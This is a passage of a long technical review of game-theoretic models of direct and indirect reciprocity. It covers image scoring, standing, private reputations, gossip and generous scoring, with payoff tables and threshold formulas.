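When intended help sometimes fails, a population of permanent partners goes through the familiar cycle of tit-for-tat, ALLC and ALLD. ALLC players can spread among tit-for-tat players because they avoid long series of retaliation. If 1% of intended help fails, the population averages 57% ALLC players, 37% tit-for-tat players and 5% ALLD players. Suzuki and Akiyama mention that Anders Eriksson and Kristian Lindgren also found cycles for direct reciprocity in larger groups.

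With changing partners, the population has no such cycles. It can settle at any mixture with 37% discriminators, however the remaining 63% are divided between ALLC and ALLD players. This 37% equals the average share of reciprocators with permanent partners because, in both cases, ALLC and ALLD players earn the same when the help that a cooperative act brings in the next round is worth exactly c.

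But the two populations respond differently to chance. With permanent partners, tit-for-tat players recover from a decline as long as their share stays above about 6%. If partners change and defectors happen to replace some of the ALLC players, the population has no tendency to return to its earlier mix. Brandt and Sigmund expect random shocks to lead to defection eventually in both cases, but the margin of safety is much smaller under image scoring.

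They also find that accidental help, given by players who intended to refuse, matters between permanent partners but makes little difference when partners change. It can let two permanently paired tit-for-tat players escape from mutual defection. Without it, they eventually stop helping each other for good, and in an endless game their average payoff falls to zero.

There are two ways to adapt tit-for-tat to changing partners. Players can help those who helped somebody else, as discriminators do, or they can help whoever comes next if they themselves received help in the last round. In Brandt and Sigmund's model, the second rule always loses to defection. A player who passes help on loses c without affecting how much help they get, because nobody looks at what they did. Brandt and Sigmund note that people nevertheless behave this way in some experiments, and they knew of no theoretical explanation.

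### When partners sometimes meet again

Permanent pairs and pairs that never meet twice are both extreme cases. Brandt and Sigmund point out that long games are less plausible for indirect reciprocity, because in a realistically small population, players who play many rounds must meet some partners repeatedly. These players can choose to rely on their own experience or on reputations.

Gilbert Roberts simulated this choice in *Evolution of direct and indirect reciprocity* (2008). Some strategies judged partners by how they had treated others, using either image scoring or standing, while another relied on the player's own experience. The simulations began with equal shares of all strategies, in populations small enough for chance to matter. As repeated meetings became more likely, image scoring lost to the experience-based strategy, but standing could still compete with it.

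*An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups* (Phelps, 2016) gives a simple example of how image scoring can lose. Its model repeatedly draws a random pair from a small group, and one of the two can help the other. In the example, a group of three has 100 such interactions, so each pair meets about 33 times. The recipient of help gains ten times what the helper loses. The table shows the payoffs Phelps estimated from 100,000 simulations of each group.

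| Members of the group | Tit-for-tat player | Discriminator (image scoring) | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocators only, of either kind | 0.90 | 0.90 | |
| Two tit-for-tat players, one defector | 0.45 | | 0.06 |
| One of each | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Two discriminators, one defector | | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Two discriminators give the defector only half as much as two tit-for-tat players do, because each can learn about the defector from the other's experience. But they earn only a third as much as the tit-for-tat players. Every time they refuse to help the defector, their own score falls, and once both have a negative score, neither helps anyone again. Two tit-for-tat players also refuse the defector, but they keep helping each other.

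In the group with one player of each kind, the discriminator earns slightly more than the tit-for-tat player (0.28 versus 0.26). The discriminator would still gain by switching to tit-for-tat, which would raise its payoff to 0.45. If the tit-for-tat player became a discriminator, its payoff would fall to 0.15.

The example also helps explain why standing did better in Roberts's simulations. Two players who follow standing would excuse each other's refusals to help the defector and could still warn each other through reputations. They would have the advantages of both strategies in the table, provided they knew why a partner had refused.

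### Do both kinds of reciprocity survive?

Phelps reaches a more favourable conclusion about image scoring than Roberts. Tit-for-tat players, discriminators, ALLC players and defectors compete in groups of six and ten, with 5 to 50 interactions per generation. For each setting, Phelps follows the replicator dynamics from 1,000 random starting mixtures. Tit-for-tat and image scoring both persist, and neither dominates.

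When repeated meetings are rare, tit-for-tat players know almost nothing about their partners and do about as well as ALLC players. In a group of ten with 13 interactions, for example, a pair meets 0.3 times on average, and replacing tit-for-tat with ALLC hardly changes the results. As the number of interactions rises, tit-for-tat becomes more common and approaches the frequency of image scoring.

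Phelps obtained similar results when help was worth 3.5 times its cost instead of ten times, although players cooperated less. Both kinds of reciprocity also persisted when players tended to copy the most common strategy, as people may do if they cannot tell which strategy works best.

Part of the disagreement with Roberts may come from how often partners meet. In the simulations with all four strategies, a pair meets at most about three times on average, and usually less, so experience has little chance to replace reputation. In the group of three, where pairs meet about 33 times, the mixtures that evolve contain somewhat more tit-for-tat players than discriminators, which fits Roberts's result.

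Phelps instead criticizes Roberts for using only one starting mixture, which does leave open what would happen if one strategy were already common. But Phelps's own results depend on players never making errors. Once the defectors have disappeared, tit-for-tat players and discriminators all help each other and earn 0.9, so neither can displace the other. How common each remains depends on the starting mixture and on what happened while there were still defectors. With errors, discriminators would keep refusing each other even after the last defector had gone, and image scoring would probably do worse.

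A third simulation seems to support image scoring even when partners meet often, but it did not compare image scoring with relying on direct experience alone. Phelps reports that Giangiacomo Bravo and Lucia Tamburino found in 2008 that image scoring led to cooperation in a trust game both when repeated meetings were likely and when they were extremely improbable. Their players did not have the option of using only their own experience. Also, when the same people meet often, an image score consists largely of direct experience.

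### Two meanings of group size

In Suzuki and Akiyama's comparison, group size is the number of people who play a single game together, whereas in Phelps's model, where people always interact in pairs, it is the number of potential partners. Phelps, Nevarez and Howes (2011), in *The Effect of Group Size and Frequency-of-Encounter on the Evolution of Cooperation*, had already treated the number of potential partners and the frequency of meetings as two separate influences.

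Cooperation is harder in larger groups, whether fixed or redrawn, because a single defector is more likely to stop everyone from helping. It is also harder when there are more potential partners but no more interactions, because each pair meets less often, which weakens tit-for-tat more than image scoring. When Phelps increased the number of potential partners from three to ten but kept interactions at 100, defection became slightly more stable and tit-for-tat lost some of its advantage over image scoring.

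Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009) expect direct reciprocity to matter most in small groups and indirect reciprocity in medium-sized groups. Phelps's results fit the prediction for small groups, but the model cannot properly test the prediction for medium-sized groups because every player can see every score, whatever the group's size. People in larger real communities are probably less well informed. Image scoring fails when people know fewer than 37% of the reputations they need, according to Brandt and Sigmund's formula with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9.

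## Records, gossip and disagreement about reputations, 2010 to 2026

Someone who knows everything a newcomer has done may still not know whether the newcomer had a good reason, and other people who watched the same acts may have judged them differently. Most of the models so far avoid these problems by assuming that everyone has the same information and judges it the same way.

### Counting defections

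Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, study how well a very simple public record can support cooperation. Each player carries a score that starts at zero and rises by one whenever they defect. Because of noise, it sometimes also rises when they cooperate. Players with fewer than K points have a good record, and those who reach K have a bad record permanently.

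Two players who meet see only each other's numerical records. Both cooperate if both records are good, and otherwise both defect. Players live for a random number of rounds, and newborns with clean records replace those who die.

A small change in K can greatly change the share of players with good records. An earlier version of the paper, *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (2019), gives an example in which players live for five rounds on average and noise adds a point after 2% of cooperative acts. If one point makes a record bad, only 25% of players have a good record in the long run. If it takes two points, the long-run share is 99% in a population that starts with clean records and 65% in one that starts with bad records.

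If K is too high, players with clean records can defect several times without consequences. But K has to rise with the length of players' lives, because otherwise noise eventually gives almost everyone a bad record.

### The payoff condition

To find out when players would follow these rules, Clark and colleagues measure payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 + g, and one who cooperates with a defector gets −l. Let μ be the share of players with good records. If lives are long and noise is rare, μ has to satisfy two conditions:

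- Newborns must not want to cheat a good partner. Their first point costs them as much as μ rounds of mutual cooperation, so g has to be smaller than μ.
- Players who are one point away from a bad record must still be willing to defect on a bad partner. If they cooperated instead, they would lose l but could go on cooperating with good partners until they next met a bad one, which is worth μ/(1−μ) on average. So l has to be larger than μ/(1−μ), or μ < l/(1+l).

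Some value of μ satisfies both conditions only if

g < l/(1+l).

With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, between 50% and 71% of players can have good records. Players cooperate only when both have good records, so at most about half of all encounters are cooperative.

In the donation game, g and l both equal c/(b−c), so the condition never holds. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player who cooperates with a defector loses 1, but simple records would work only if that loss were more than 2.

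Cooperation fails in the donation game for the same reason as under image scoring, because a defection adds one point to the player's record and saves c, whoever the partner is. Players have a reason to tell good partners from bad ones only if cooperating lowers their payoff much more when the partner defects than when the partner cooperates. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is far less risky when others join in.

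The same reasoning applies to groups. In a public goods game, players can adopt the strategy of contributing only if all their current partners have good records, but Clark and colleagues find that this works only if a contributor gives up sufficiently less when others contribute too. The n-person donation game doesn't meet this condition, because a contributor always gives up c. Suzuki and Akiyama's strict discriminators resist both ALLC and ALLD under image scoring, but they aren't an exception, because a player who helped every group in the early rounds and stopped once cooperation had collapsed would do better than they do.

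### Recording what the partner did

The problem largely disappears if records also include how the partner acted. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, prove that such records can support almost full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, including the donation game, if players live long and noise is rare. Players lose their good standing for defecting on a cooperator but not for defecting on a defector. Observers don't need to know the partner's own record, because a partner in good standing would have cooperated.

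This solution requires both players to act. If one player only receives help, as in Nowak and Sigmund's model, that player does nothing that could show whether a refusal was justified.

Clark and colleagues also find that records of a player's own acts are enough if players can walk away from a partner. Walking away punishes a defector, but nobody gains by walking away from a cooperator, so it doesn't have to be recorded as an offence. Without this option, strategies more complicated than counting points can support full cooperation if g is less than both 1 and l. The donation game is just outside this range because g equals l.

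### One misread act

Everyone who looks up a record in these models sees the same thing. Suppose instead that players form private opinions under simple standing. A helps B, but D misreads this as a refusal and thinks A is bad. If D then meets A, D refuses to help and considers this justified. C, who saw A help, thinks D has refused a good player and is therefore bad. C may later refuse to help D, and anyone who still thinks D is good will then think C is bad.

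If everyone had made the same mistake about A, A would have gone without help for a while, but nobody would have lost their good reputation by refusing to help.

In 2010, Satoshi Uchida examined how private information affects the best-known norms. Researchers who model private information have to track every player's opinion of every other player, so most relied on simulations until Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) found an approximate mathematical solution in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*. In their model, all players are discriminators who use the same norm and observe the same acts, but each may misread an act independently of the others.

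The norms differ in whether they let people settle a disagreement. The table shows how two observers judge a donor if one thinks the recipient is good and the other thinks the recipient bad.

| Norm | Donor helps | Donor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Both say good | Both say bad |
| Simple standing | Both say good | They disagree |
| Stern judging | They disagree | They disagree |
| Shunning | They disagree | Both say bad |

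Under simple standing, observers agree about anyone who helps, and most players' actions in a cooperative population are helpful. Under stern judging, a disagreement about one player always leads to a disagreement about the next. Even if misreadings are very rare, every player in a large population ends up seen as good by half of the others and bad by the rest, so opinions are no more informative than random guesses.

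The next table gives payoffs calculated with Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's method for the earlier example, in which b = 3, c = 1, 10% of intended help fails, and 10% of acts are misread. Opinions are private, and nearly everyone is a discriminator.

| Norm | Good reputations, public | Good reputations, private | Discriminator | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 36% | 36% | 0.64 | 1.31 | 0.27 |
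| Simple standing | 83% | 75% | 1.36 | 1.37 | 0.80 |
| Stern judging | 83% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| Shunning | 36% | 11% | 0.20 | −0.42 | 0.27 |

Stern judging and simple standing do equally well with public reputations, but with private ones stern judging lets defectors take over. Under stern judging, players' actions then have no effect on their average reputation, so those who never cooperate do best. Simple standing still keeps defectors out, although players who always cooperate (ALLC) have a tiny advantage.

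In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023), Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that simple standing can keep cooperation stable when opinions are private, but stern judging never can. In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues had already simulated the leading eight norms with private and noisy information. Most were no longer stable, and even where one did evolve, frequent errors could reduce cooperation considerably.

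### How much agreement is enough

Under simple standing, helping someone improves a donor's reputation only among observers who think the recipient is good. The donor doesn't know who these observers are, but can use their own opinion of the recipient to guess how many there are. In the example, if a discriminator thinks someone is good, 84% of the others agree. If a discriminator thinks someone is bad, 48% of the others still think that person is good, and they see a refusal to help as unjustified.

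After allowing for errors, an act of help therefore brings the donor

- 0.61b if the donor thinks the recipient is good
- 0.35b if the donor thinks the recipient is bad.

Discriminating is the best strategy if c lies between these two values, that is, if help is worth between about 1.6 and 2.9 times its cost. With b = 3 and c = 1, the ratio is slightly above the upper limit, so a player does better by helping even people they think are bad. If both error rates fall to 1%, the lower limit drops to 1.04, but the upper limit hardly changes.

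Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, show that the stability of cooperation generally depends on how strongly people's opinions are correlated. If opinions are statistically independent, donors cannot use their own view of a recipient to predict what observers think of that recipient. Helping then brings the same return whether or not the donor thinks well of the recipient, so the donor has no reason to discriminate. They prove that no cooperative norm can be stable under these conditions.

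This may explain why studies of private opinions have reached different conclusions. In *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, Perret, Krellner and Han compared all possible moral rules under private assessment. They found that many rules were stable when there were no errors, but none were when errors occurred. Simple standing does better in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model because everybody watches the same act. If someone fails to help a popular player, most observers lower their opinion of that person at the same time, so their opinions stay correlated.

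### Gossip

People can also bring their opinions closer together by talking. Mari Kawakatsu, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin (2024) calculated how much gossip is needed for cooperation. They considered gossip in which people adopt the opinions of randomly chosen peers and gossip in which they consult a single source. The two are mathematically equivalent once the amount of one is converted into the amount of the other. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) likewise uses gossip to move between the two standard assumptions, from private opinions and the most disagreement when there is no gossip to public opinions when gossip is endless.

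For example, suppose people follow stern judging and their opinions are independent unless they gossip. With b = 3, c = 1 and the same error rates of 10%, discriminators resist defectors if at least 30% of pairs of people got their opinion of a given player from the same source.

If everyone can consult the same person, about 55% of the population have to do so, because two people share that source only if both consulted it. If people copy random peers instead, each person in a population of 100 has to copy someone else's opinion about 18 times for each player they might meet, and this number grows in proportion to the population. A central source is therefore much more practical in a large community, but everyone who relies on it also shares its mistakes.

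Under simple standing, the required share of pairs is 39% instead of 30%. With less gossip than that, discriminators lose to ALLC players rather than to defectors.

Kawakatsu and colleagues also found that biased gossip can either help or harm cooperation, depending on the direction and the strength of the bias.

### Looking more than once

People may also come to agree without talking to each other if each has seen enough. In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) let observers combine several observations of a player before judging. This leads to agreement and maintains cooperation, as long as observers tolerate some bad actions. The simplest version, "look twice, forgive once", is the same idea as Berger's tolerant scoring. In their model, the approach also works for second-order norms, and even when people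 in the same population follow different norms.

The next table shows the effect of additional observations under a first-order rule when 10% of intended help fails and observers misread 10% of acts. Each observer sees different acts by the same player.

| Rule for a good reputation | ALLC player is good | Two observers disagree about ALLC | ALLD player is good | Two observers disagree about ALLD |
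|---|---|---|---|---|
| One act, must look like help | 82% | 30% | 10% | 18% |
| Two acts, at least one must look like help | 97% | 6% | 19% | 31% |
| Four acts, at least two must look like help | 98% | 4% | 5% | 10% |

Observers who look at two of a player's actions and forgive one bad one almost eliminate their disagreements about cooperators, but they more often judge defectors to be good. Observers who look at four actions judge both cooperators and defectors more accurately than those who look at one. When the rule can evolve in Michel-Mata and colleagues' model, selection favours several observations and some tolerance, though players usually don't evolve to use all the information available.

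Observers can also keep a running score for each person instead of calling people good or bad. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* examines leading-eight norms with such scores. Players help anyone whose score is above a threshold. One misread act changes a score slightly but rarely moves it across the threshold, so errors tend to correct themselves. Four of the norms remain robust when information is private and unreliable.

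### Judging the recipient too

In all these models, observers change their opinion of the donor but not of the recipient. Kobe University (2026) reported a study by Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues, *Indirect reciprocity with dual private assessment*, in which observers update their opinions of both. A rule called recipient image scoring, under which observers judge anyone who receives help as good and anyone who is refused help as bad, worked particularly well.

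In the earlier example, only D thought A was bad. If C helps A while the others watch, everybody then considers A good, which corrects D's mistake. This happens however much the observers disagreed before. If each observer misreads 5% of acts, any two who watch the same act will disagree about the recipient only 9.5% of the time.

But when D refuses to help A, the rule also leads everyone to agree that A is bad, although A has done nothing wrong. Tham points out that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion and bullying if people treat someone badly just because others do.

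The team used the supercomputer Fugaku to test more than a million combinations of norms. They found 61 that were both evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative, and all 61 included some way of updating the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's. This is strong evidence that judging recipients helps when opinions are private, at least within the set of norms they tested. Kobe University quotes Tham as saying that whether people form reputations this way is still an empirical question.

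Norms that update the recipient's reputation can compensate victims of defection. *Study describes evolution of double-sided social norms for cooperative interactions* (2023) reports on an earlier model by Yohsuke Murase and colleagues, in which some stable norms improve a player's reputation after someone defects on them. Recipient image scoring, by contrast, treats the defection as evidence against the victim.

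### Reputations that stop at the border

People often share information within a group but not with outsiders. If no information leaves the group, players who join strangers after regrouping arrive without a reputation. Suppose members of a group know everything about each other, and trust outsiders because they know nothing about them. With b = 3 and c = 1, the earlier condition q > c/b then requires that more than a third of a player's encounters be with their own group. If the population consists of four equal groups and partners are drawn at random from all of them, only about a quarter of encounters are within the group, so the condition fails.

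Mitsuhiro Nakamura and Naoki Masuda (2012) studied groups that are only partly separated. Players interact within and across groups, and each group forms a shared opinion of everybody, including outsiders. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) uses a similar model of shared opinions, in which one observer judges an act and broadcasts the verdict only within the group.

Each group then behaves like a single observer with a private opinion, so players who refuse to help because of their own group's mistake lose their reputation only in other groups. Players therefore have a better reputation in their own group than in others. The table shows the difference when there are many groups and most encounters are between members of different groups.

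| Norm | Rate of each error | Good reputation in own group | Good reputation in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 10% | 84% | 75% |
| Simple standing | 1% | 98% | 97% |
| Stern judging | 10% | 86% | 50% |
| Stern judging | 1% | 99% | 50% |

Since discriminators help people they consider good, they help members of their own group more often than outsiders. In earlier models, this favouritism came from a double standard, under which helping an insider is good but helping an outsider is bad. Nakamura and Masuda found that it can emerge and be evolutionarily stable even if everyone judges insiders and outsiders by the same norm. Under simple standing, favouritism nearly disappears when errors are rare, but under stern judging it persists no matter how rare errors are.

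It may still be hard for a population to move from stern judging to simple standing, the more lenient norm. Nakamura and Masuda found that when groups with different norms compete, neither of these two norms can invade the other if there are enough groups.

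## One model for experience and reputation, 2021

Roberts and Phelps let strategies based on experience compete with strategies based on reputation, but each of their simulations only shows which strategy does better for the values chosen. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, looked for conditions that can be calculated. Their players all form private opinions by the same kind of rule, but differ in how much attention they pay to a partner's dealings with others.

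### Players who mix up their partners

According to Springer Nature Communities' *The Evolution of a Unified Framework of Reciprocity*, the idea grew out of a project on "crosstalk". In that project, Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues studied people who play several repeated games at once, each with a different partner (*Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, 2018). Players remember each partner separately, but sometimes react to the person they played last instead of the one they are playing now.

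Suppose Alice has helped Bob, and Charlie has then defected on him. If Bob plays tit-for-tat, he should help Alice next, but crosstalk may make him refuse. He may be confusing Alice with Charlie or passing on the treatment he received, but the effect on cooperation is the same.

If everyone else plays tit-for-tat, a single ALLD player eventually turns the whole population into defectors, however rare crosstalk is. Generous tit-for-tat players can limit the damage because they forgive a defection with probability q and otherwise play tit-for-tat. In an example with 16 players, b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/3, they earn more than a lone defector as long as crosstalk affects less than 41% of decisions. If the players sit in a circle and play only with their two neighbours, the limit rises to 85%, because a player's last partner is then often the current one too.

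Reiter and colleagues find that the level of forgiveness that gives cooperators the largest advantage over a defector first rises with crosstalk and then falls. Forgiveness stops defection from spreading, but the defector also benefits from it. Once crosstalk is so common that defection spreads anyway, it is better to forgive less.

Crosstalk makes Bob punish Alice for what Charlie did. Under indirect reciprocity, Alice would punish Charlie for what he did to Bob, but she has to know about a game she did not play. The 2021 model adds this information.

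### Four numbers

The model repeatedly draws two of n players at random for one round of the prisoner's dilemma. After each round, the game either ends or continues with a new random pair. Players carry their opinions of each other from round to round, and cooperate with anyone they currently consider good. A strategy consists of four probabilities, (y, p, q, λ):

- y is the probability of considering a stranger good
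- p is the probability of considering a partner good after they cooperate
- q is the probability of considering a partner good after they defect
- λ, the receptivity, is the probability of updating an opinion after seeing the person play with somebody else.

In this section, q therefore measures forgiveness instead of the chance of knowing a reputation. Players always update their opinion after their own games. With λ = 0 they ignore everything else, which is direct reciprocity. With λ = 1 they treat all of a person's actions alike, which is indirect reciprocity under a first-order norm. Several familiar strategies fit into this scheme:

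| Strategy | y | p | q | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 | 1 | 1 | any |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | any |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Image scoring with two scores | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous scoring | 1 | 1 | between 0 and 1 | 1 |

Players see their own games correctly, but they misread each action in other people's games with probability ε.

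Even players with λ = 1 keep their own experience, though it soon goes out of date. In a population of 50, there is only a 2% chance that a partner will play nobody else before the two meet again. Because partners usually play others between meetings, even a small λ has a large effect. Schmid (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, calculates that players who take note of only 10% of what they see in other people's games base about 83% of their decisions about a former partner on that partner's behaviour towards others.

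### How much to forgive

Let δ be the probability that two players who have just met will meet again. Suppose everyone else plays generous tit-for-tat, and one player considers refusing to help a partner. The refusal saves c. If the two meet again, the partner will help with probability q instead of certainty, so the refusal costs δ(1 − q)b on average. The player neither gains nor loses if this equals c, which gives

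q = 1 − c/(δb).

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, players forgive 63% of defections. Per Molander described this strategy in 1985, and Nowak and Sigmund did so in 1992.

If everyone else uses generous scoring, a refusal matters in the player's next game with anybody. Let θ be the probability that there will be such a game. The next partner is the same person with probability 1/(n−1). Otherwise it is someone who saw the refusal from outside and may have misread it, which reduces the average effect of the refusal by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The player is indifferent if

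θ(1 − q)b × [1 + (n−2)(1−2ε)] / (n−1) = c.

Schmid and colleagues express the same condition in terms of δ:

q = 1 − [1 + (n−2)δ] / [1 + (n−2)(1−2ε)] × c/(δb).

With 50 players, ε = 0.1 and the same values as before, players forgive 58% of defections. If δ is only 0.1, they can still forgive 51%. Generous tit-for-tat cannot work when δ is that low, because q would have to be negative.

Generous scoring uses no more information than image scoring, but ALLC players no longer do better than discriminators, who punish defectors. Forgiveness reduces the payoff a player loses by refusing to help. At the right level of q, this loss is exactly c, and the slope that favoured ALLC over discriminators becomes zero.

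A single newcomer then earns the same with any strategy, however complicated. Generous scoring is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by being the only one to change. This result holds against any strategy, whereas Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested the leading eight only against the strategies in their list.

But a newcomer doesn't lose anything by changing either. Schmid points out that neither generous strategy is evolutionarily stable, so other strategies can spread by chance. ALLD does best if players become slightly more forgiving than the formula allows, and ALLC does best if they become slightly less forgiving. Under indirect reciprocity with misread actions, q therefore has to be exactly right, but under direct reciprocity without errors, being less forgiving is harmless because everyone cooperates anyway and even tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium.

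Ohtsuki studied strategies of this kind in 2004. He also found a state in which everyone cooperates, but only defection was stable against small changes, and he concluded that first-order strategies could not sustain cooperation. The two results are compatible because nobody in a generous scoring population has a reason to switch strategies, but nothing brings the population back once it has drifted away.

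### The two thresholds

Since q cannot be negative, each strategy needs a minimum chance that a pair will meet again. For generous tit-for-tat, it is the familiar

δ ≥ c/b.

For generous scoring, it is

δ ≥ c / [b + (n−2)((1−2ε)b − c)].

With n = 50, b = 1.8 and c = 1, direct reciprocity requires δ to be at least 0.56. If observers misread 10% of actions, indirect reciprocity requires only 0.04. The difference is large because under indirect reciprocity the next game can be with anyone. Indirect reciprocity requires a 69% chance of another game with anyone in the population, whereas direct reciprocity requires a 56% chance of another game with the same partner. Misreading raises the requirement for indirect reciprocity, but in a population of 50 it is still much easier to meet.

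The table gives each threshold as an average number of games per player. Its last column shows how often players cooperate if everyone uses the strategy.

| Strategy | Actions of others misread | Minimum δ | Games per player | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous tit-for-tat | any share | 0.56 | 61 | 100% |
| Generous scoring | 1% | 0.03 | 1.3 | 99% |
| Generous scoring | 10% | 0.04 | 2.3 | 85% |
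| Generous scoring | 20% | 0.18 | 11 | 60% |
| Generous scoring | 22% | 0.46 | 41 | 53% |
| Generous scoring | 23% | impossible | | |

Indirect reciprocity has the lower threshold as long as ε is below (1 − c/b)/2, which is 0.22 here. When b is three times c, the limit is 0.33. But generous scoring already produces much less cooperation than generous tit-for-tat when ε is well below the limit, because players keep refusing to help people whose actions they have misread. Longer games don't increase cooperation, since the level in the last column does not depend on δ.

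In a population of 1,000, the threshold for indirect reciprocity at ε = 0.1 falls to 0.002. The lower threshold doesn't make cooperation much easier, because any given pair in a large population is also much less likely to meet again. The chance of another game with somebody still has to be about 69%.

Direct reciprocity is better at high error rates only because the model assumes that people never misread their own games. If they misread their own games as often as other people's, both kinds of reciprocity become impossible at about the same error rate, and direct reciprocity never works where indirect reciprocity fails. With 10% errors in both, the thresholds are 0.69 for direct and 0.04 for indirect reciprocity.

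Schmid also calculates the effect of other problems:

- If players see only 1% of other people's games, the threshold for indirect reciprocity in the example rises from 0.04 to 0.50, which is hardly better than relying on experience.
- If defectors can pass off their defections as cooperation, indirect reciprocity fails once they succeed more than about 45% of the time, even if nobody ever mistakes cooperation for defection.
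- If players do the opposite of what they intend in 10% of cases, the effect on both thresholds is the same as reducing the benefit of help by 20%.

### Mixing the two sources

Schmid and colleagues prove that if a cooperative equilibrium exists for some λ between 0 and 1, one also exists for λ = 0 or λ = 1. Combining experience and reputation therefore never makes cooperation possible where both fail on their own.

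The reason is visible in the threshold for any λ:

δ ≥ c / [b + λ(n−2)((1−2ε)b − c)].

A higher λ always lowers the threshold if information about others is reliable enough for (1−2ε)b to exceed c, and always raises it otherwise. In the example with 10% misreading, the threshold is 0.56 for λ = 0, 0.26 for λ = 0.1 and 0.04 for λ = 1. If observers misread 30% of actions, taking note of 5% of other people's games raises the threshold from 0.56 to 0.89.

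If errors are very rare and neither generous strategy can sustain full cooperation, no other strategy in this game can, however sophisticated. This result covers what is possible in equilibrium, but not how players would get there.

### Which kind evolves

Schmid and colleagues simulated 50 players who could change their strategies, with b = 5 and c = 1. Occasionally, a player either tries a random new strategy or compares payoffs with another player and may copy that player's strategy. In the main simulations, a player who compares payoffs with someone earning 0.1 more per game copies them about 73% of the time. New strategies are so rare that each one takes over or disappears before the next appears.

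Players could choose λ = 0 or λ = 1, and any values of y, p and q. The population started with only defectors.

| Chance of meeting again (δ) | Average meetings of a pair that meets | Actions of others misread | What spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 10% | Defection |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1% | Cooperation, mostly through indirect reciprocity |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1% | Cooperation, mostly through direct reciprocity |

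Indirect reciprocity spread when pairs met a moderate number of times and information was reliable. When they met very often, direct reciprocity was more common.

This does not follow from the thresholds alone. In the first row, defectors predominated even though both kinds of cooperative equilibrium exist, since δ only has to reach 0.2 for direct reciprocity and 0.007 for indirect reciprocity. When pairs met infinitely often, direct reciprocity produced more cooperation than indirect reciprocity even if nobody misread anything.

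One reason is that indirect reciprocity needs a larger group of cooperators to get started. Suppose the population is very large, nobody makes errors, and some players forgive a third of defections while the rest always defect. With b = 5 and c = 1, the cooperators do better than defectors if their share is above the following levels:

| Chance of meeting again (δ) | Direct reciprocity | Indirect reciprocity |
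|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 17% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 13% | 30% |

Under indirect reciprocity, the required share is c/[b(1−q)], regardless of how often pairs meet. It can never fall below c/b, which was also the lower limit for image scoring in long games.

At δ = 0.99, for example, a 20% minority of cooperators can spread through direct reciprocity. They always help each other and earn an average of 0.53 per game, compared with 0.34 for defectors. Under indirect reciprocity, cooperators keep damaging their reputations by refusing to help defectors, so they help each other only 59% of the time. They earn an average of 0.21 per game, compared with 0.33 for defectors.

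Indirect reciprocity has an advantage once cooperators are common, because a defector's reputation spreads faster than other players can learn about the defector from experience. If δ is 0.9, a lone defector among these cooperators earns 2.0 per game under direct reciprocity but 1.7 under indirect reciprocity. This may help explain why indirect reciprocity did well in the second scenario despite needing more cooperators at the start. The advantage disappears as δ approaches 1, since everyone eventually learns about the defector either way.

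Even in the second scenario, players cooperated only 77% of the time in the main simulations. That fell to 53% when payoffs had less influence on whom they copied, and to 62% when payoffs had more.

### Frequent new strategies

Indirect reciprocity also suffers more when players often try new strategies. With more than about one new strategy per generation (a mutation rate of 2% among 50 players), cooperation through indirect reciprocity declines quickly, while direct reciprocity is hardly affected. This is consistent with indirect reciprocity's need for a large group of cooperators, because frequent experimentation keeps many other strategies in the population. In the simulations, frequent experimentation made populations of cooperators easier to invade and populations of defectors harder to invade.

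When Schmid and colleagues let players choose between the two kinds of reciprocity at this mutation rate, indirect reciprocity predominated under a much narrower range of conditions. It lost its advantage when mutations were rare but players saw only 1% of other people's games.

The outcome also depends on which strategies players can choose. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* adds generalized reciprocity, in which players treat the next person as the last one treated them. When new strategies rarely arise, this option usually reduces cooperation. In one example, where δ was 0.999 and observers misread one action in a thousand, players without this option cooperated mostly through direct reciprocity. With it, the population spent 38% of the time using direct reciprocity, 32% using indirect reciprocity and 30% using generalized reciprocity, during which it rarely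 cooperated.

Cooperation is again unstable because, as long as everyone cooperates, people who respond to help by helping someone else earn as much as direct reciprocators and can replace them by chance. Defectors then exploit them. When players tried new strategies about 10% of the time, direct reciprocity prevailed and cooperation was common. Trying new strategies often therefore harms indirect reciprocity, but it can make direct reciprocity more stable.

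### Beyond first-order strategies and random pairs

The main results apply to first-order strategies, which judge a person by a single action. Schmid also tested players who distinguish between good, neutral and bad. Those who refuse only bad partners, and so usually forgive a first defection, withstood both ALLC and ALLD at every λ tested. When they competed with these two strategies at λ = 0.1, they made up the population 65% of the time and defectors 33%. Their rule resembles Berger's tolerant scoring, and its success suggests that a slightly longer memory can replace the exact level of forgiveness that generous scoring requires.

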